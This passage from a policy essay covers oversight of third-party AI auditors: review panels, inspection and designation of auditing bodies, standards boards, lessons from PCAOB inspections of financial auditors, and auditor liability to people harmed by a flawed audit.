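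A city could go further and use separate panels for scope and findings. Claimants, the agency and the vendor would sit on the scope panel, while three reviewers with no tie to any of them would check the findings. At $1,000 a day for five days each, the reviewers would add $15,000 to a $110,000 audit. They might misread the evidence, for instance by treating an unanswered letter as a sign of guilt, so they should be able to question claimants, who would still have no vote on the findings.

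A less expensive safeguard is to have any reviewer who disagrees with a finding publish a short signed explanation beside it. Readers can then see how firm the finding is, although a vendor may quote a lone dissenter in its sales material.

### The same limits for developers

The vendor has at least as much at stake in the result as the claimants do, and usually has more means of protecting its interest, so both should face the same limits. The vendor, the agency and the claimants' panel could each propose questions, correct factual errors in a draft, publish a reply and ask other auditors to recheck a finding. None could change a finding or choose who makes it. Kalkar and colleagues give companies a formal chance to respond to and dispute findings, but describe no equivalent for the people affected.

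An auditing body can hold the vendor and the claimants to the same limits while giving the claimants more help. The vendor has engineers and lawyers who understand the tool, so paying for the panel's technical adviser reduces an imbalance without giving claimants any power over the finding.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that both the people who benefit from a model and the people it harms should be represented when auditors decide what to examine. They accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but want the agreements to be public so that readers know what the auditor may not tell them.

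Manheim and colleagues also warn against auditors becoming too helpful. If a developer quietly fixes each fault the auditor finds, the audit becomes a stage of product development and nobody outside learns how unsafe the system was. They think the auditor should report a fault even after the developer has corrected it. For example, the benefits vendor might see a draft report and cut the share of flagged people who are honest from 75 to 40 per cent before publication. It would deserve credit for the improvement, but 450 honest people would still have been investigated, and the report should include them.

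### Checking the auditing body's work

An impartial auditor can still be incompetent. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from the outside which firms can do the work. An agency or a claimants' panel would find it no easier, so someone has to check auditors' competence on their behalf.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body designate auditors for defined kinds of work. An organisation that evaluates AI tutors in classrooms well would not automatically qualify to assess whether a model can attack computer networks. Organisations could combine their skills, as long as one remained responsible for the whole audit. A welfare-rights group could then join an audit of the benefits tool without employing its own statisticians.

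Strict entry requirements could still shut such groups out. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warned that credentials could narrow participation and reduce the supply of evaluators. Requiring designation only for audits with legal effect could limit this, since newspapers and claimants' unions would remain free to investigate without it.

Before designating an auditing body, the overseer could set a proficiency test. For example, every applicant could review the same 200 closed benefits cases, including 20 that the agency recorded as fraud only because the claimant had moved and never received a letter. A team that accepted all 20 as fraud would show a weakness that a list of qualifications would not reveal. Kalkar and colleagues want accredited providers to run such tests under an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 17043.

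Once auditors are working, the overseer would review some finished audits, choosing some at random, some because the stakes were high, and some because of credible complaints. It would then accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. The auditor would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments and could lose its designation.

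The size of the random sample matters. Imagine that an auditing body completes 60 audits in a year and does six of them carelessly. The chance that a random sample includes at least one careless audit is:

5 audits sampled: 42 per cent

15 audits sampled: 84 per cent

These odds hold only if nobody can guess which audits the overseer will pick. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners at accountancy firms could often predict when an internal inspection would come and which audit it would cover, and that their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a team that got a good rating then returned to its earlier level of effort. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore choose its sample after the audits are finished.

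Auditors also need a right of appeal, because an overseer under pressure from industry might otherwise remove an auditor that reports too many faults. ABET, the US non-profit that accredits engineering degrees, combines published criteria and expert reviews with formal appeals. An overseer of AI auditors should also publish its reasons when it withdraws a designation or rejects a complaint. California's SB 813 lists grounds for suspending an IVO, and AB 1405 lets the public report misconduct, but someone still has to review audits that nobody has complained about.

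### Standards boards, certificates and professional codes

Inspectors need standards to judge an audit against. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would write standards for how auditors work and keep revising them, arguing that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. Early in 2023, for example, programmers built AutoGPT, which used a language model to carry out plans in several steps, a use that no earlier audit of the model had tested. No organisation currently has the authority to declare an old standard obsolete.

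People harmed by algorithms rarely help write standards, and Manheim and colleagues want the board to change that by working with them over the long term instead of consulting them once. They also want companies to take part, because safety rules work better in industries that accept them. But taking part gives companies an opportunity to weaken the rules, which Manheim and colleagues note has happened in other fields. The idea has already met political resistance in California, where the legislature removed a commission of roughly this kind from SB 813.

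ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. It adds to the general rules on certifiers' competence and impartiality. A certifier following it would check whether the benefits vendor has a sound process for testing its tool and handling complaints, but a vendor with such a process could still sell a tool that mostly flags honest people.

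The UK government concentrated on individual auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, set out plans for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with a voluntary code is sensible for a young profession, but such a code gives a claimant little protection from an auditor who ignores it.

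| Approach | What it covers | What happens to a poor auditor | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards board, as Manheim and colleagues propose | How auditors should work | Depends on who enforces the standards | Careless work that follows the standard on paper |
| Quality review, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | A sample of finished audits | Repeats the work, or loses assignments or its designation | Careless audits outside the sample |
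| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Organisations that certify management systems | Can lose its accreditation | Harm from a tool whose vendor has good procedures |
| The UK's 2025 plan | The conduct and skills of individuals | Little, while the code is voluntary | Poor work by qualified people |

These approaches would work better together. Quality review seems the most urgent for the benefits tool, because only someone who reopens the auditor's files would see whether she traced the people who stopped answering letters.

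### Whether inspections improved financial audits

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board offers the best evidence on inspecting auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) examined audits of the procedures companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. When PCAOB inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's work, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained misstatements. Its fees also rose, which suggests that better audits cost more.

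Some foreign governments barred the board's inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies and found higher-quality audits where inspectors were allowed in, though the countries that barred them may have differed in other ways too. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection also improved foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States. This suggests that auditors changed their general habits as well as their work on the files that inspectors were likely to open.

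Other countries have created similar boards. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines them worldwide. *Auditing the auditors*, an Amsterdam Business School interview about the research, reports that the boards improved audit quality, with some evidence that published findings and enforcement contributed.

The threat of losing clients seems to explain little of this. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman examined 483 of the American board's reports and found that bad ones did not reduce an audit firm's market share, according to the finance magazine CFO. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries. Most believed that auditors often changed their procedures in response to inspections. The inspectors thought auditors did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement.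 They were judging the effect of their own work, but their explanation fits the other findings. It also suggests that an AI overseer should not rely on vendors or agencies to drop a bad auditor.

Like the Gujarat experiment's results, these apply better to repeatable work, such as counting wrong flags, than to audits of whether a model conceals its aims.

### The accounting board since 2025

The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The Big Four are the accountancy firms whose clients make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked for the board as a lawyer for 12 years, considers why the results improved so much. He calculates that the 2025 rate would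 have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Either the firms improved sharply or the inspections became more lenient. Kramer suspects leniency but calls any answer speculative. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask its parent agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to review the final one. The law keeps these exchanges secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone removed the inspectors' findings. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why, without naming the audited companies.

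Politicians have also put pressure on the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC appoints the board's five members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can replace them without cause. SEC chairmen under both parties have changed the board's leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members, including a chairman who is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026).

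The board's budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million in 2026 (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). In November the board approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear, and a five-year plan to overhaul inspections and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) adds that the board plans to engage more closely with investors. But *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

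Compulsory fees therefore protected the board from the firms it inspects, but not from the government that appoints its members and approves its budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an AI overseer might be safer outside government. An outside overseer would need another source of authority, and the industry might capture it more easily. Fixed terms for members, with removal only for stated misconduct, would help in either case if the courts allowed them.

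### What an auditor owes to people who are not its clients

Inspecting auditors can correct carelessness, but it does not compensate people harmed by an auditor's mistake. Fathom describes liability as almost entirely unresolved in cases where a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Courts would probably start from older cases about accountants and product certifiers.

A client can sue its auditor for breach of contract, but other people who relied on the audit have a harder time holding the auditor liable. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on audited accounts when lending money to a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the auditors could be liable to the lender for fraud but not for negligence alone, because liability for negligence could have exposed them to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate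 time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now also allow claims by a limited group whom the auditor knew the report was meant to guide, and California's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992).

A city agency that bought the benefits tool because of a favourable audit might belong to such a group. A claimant probably would not, because she never saw the report and so did not rely on it. Courts are also more willing to compensate physical injury than lost money. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes she had bought because of the magazine's seal of approval.

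European patients have had some success suing certifiers. Women with faulty breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when the body is liable to them. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. People harmed by AI that a notified body has certified may try the same argument.

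Legislators could give claimants a right to sue a careless auditor directly. ForHumanity, a non-profit that offers AI audit services, proposed to NTIA that auditors be liable for "false assurance of compliance". The damages could be large for a small firm. If each of the 450 honest claimants lost $5,000, the total would be about 20 times the fee for a $110,000 audit. A cap on damages and compulsory insurance would make the risk manageable, though Brown says auditors still lack insurance designed for this work.

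The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would by contrast protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report could still face a claim, but one who signed without reading the evidence might not. The draft concerns catastrophic risks from the most capable models, so those unable to sue could include people injured in a disaster that a careful audit might have prevented.

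There are good reasons to give auditors some protection from lawsuits. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, and a large developer could sue to punish an honest adverse report. But legislators could bar that kind of lawsuit without protecting auditors who carelessly approve a system. Blanket immunity would make leniency more attractive wherever companies choose their auditors, because people harmed could no longer sue the auditor over a careless favourable report.
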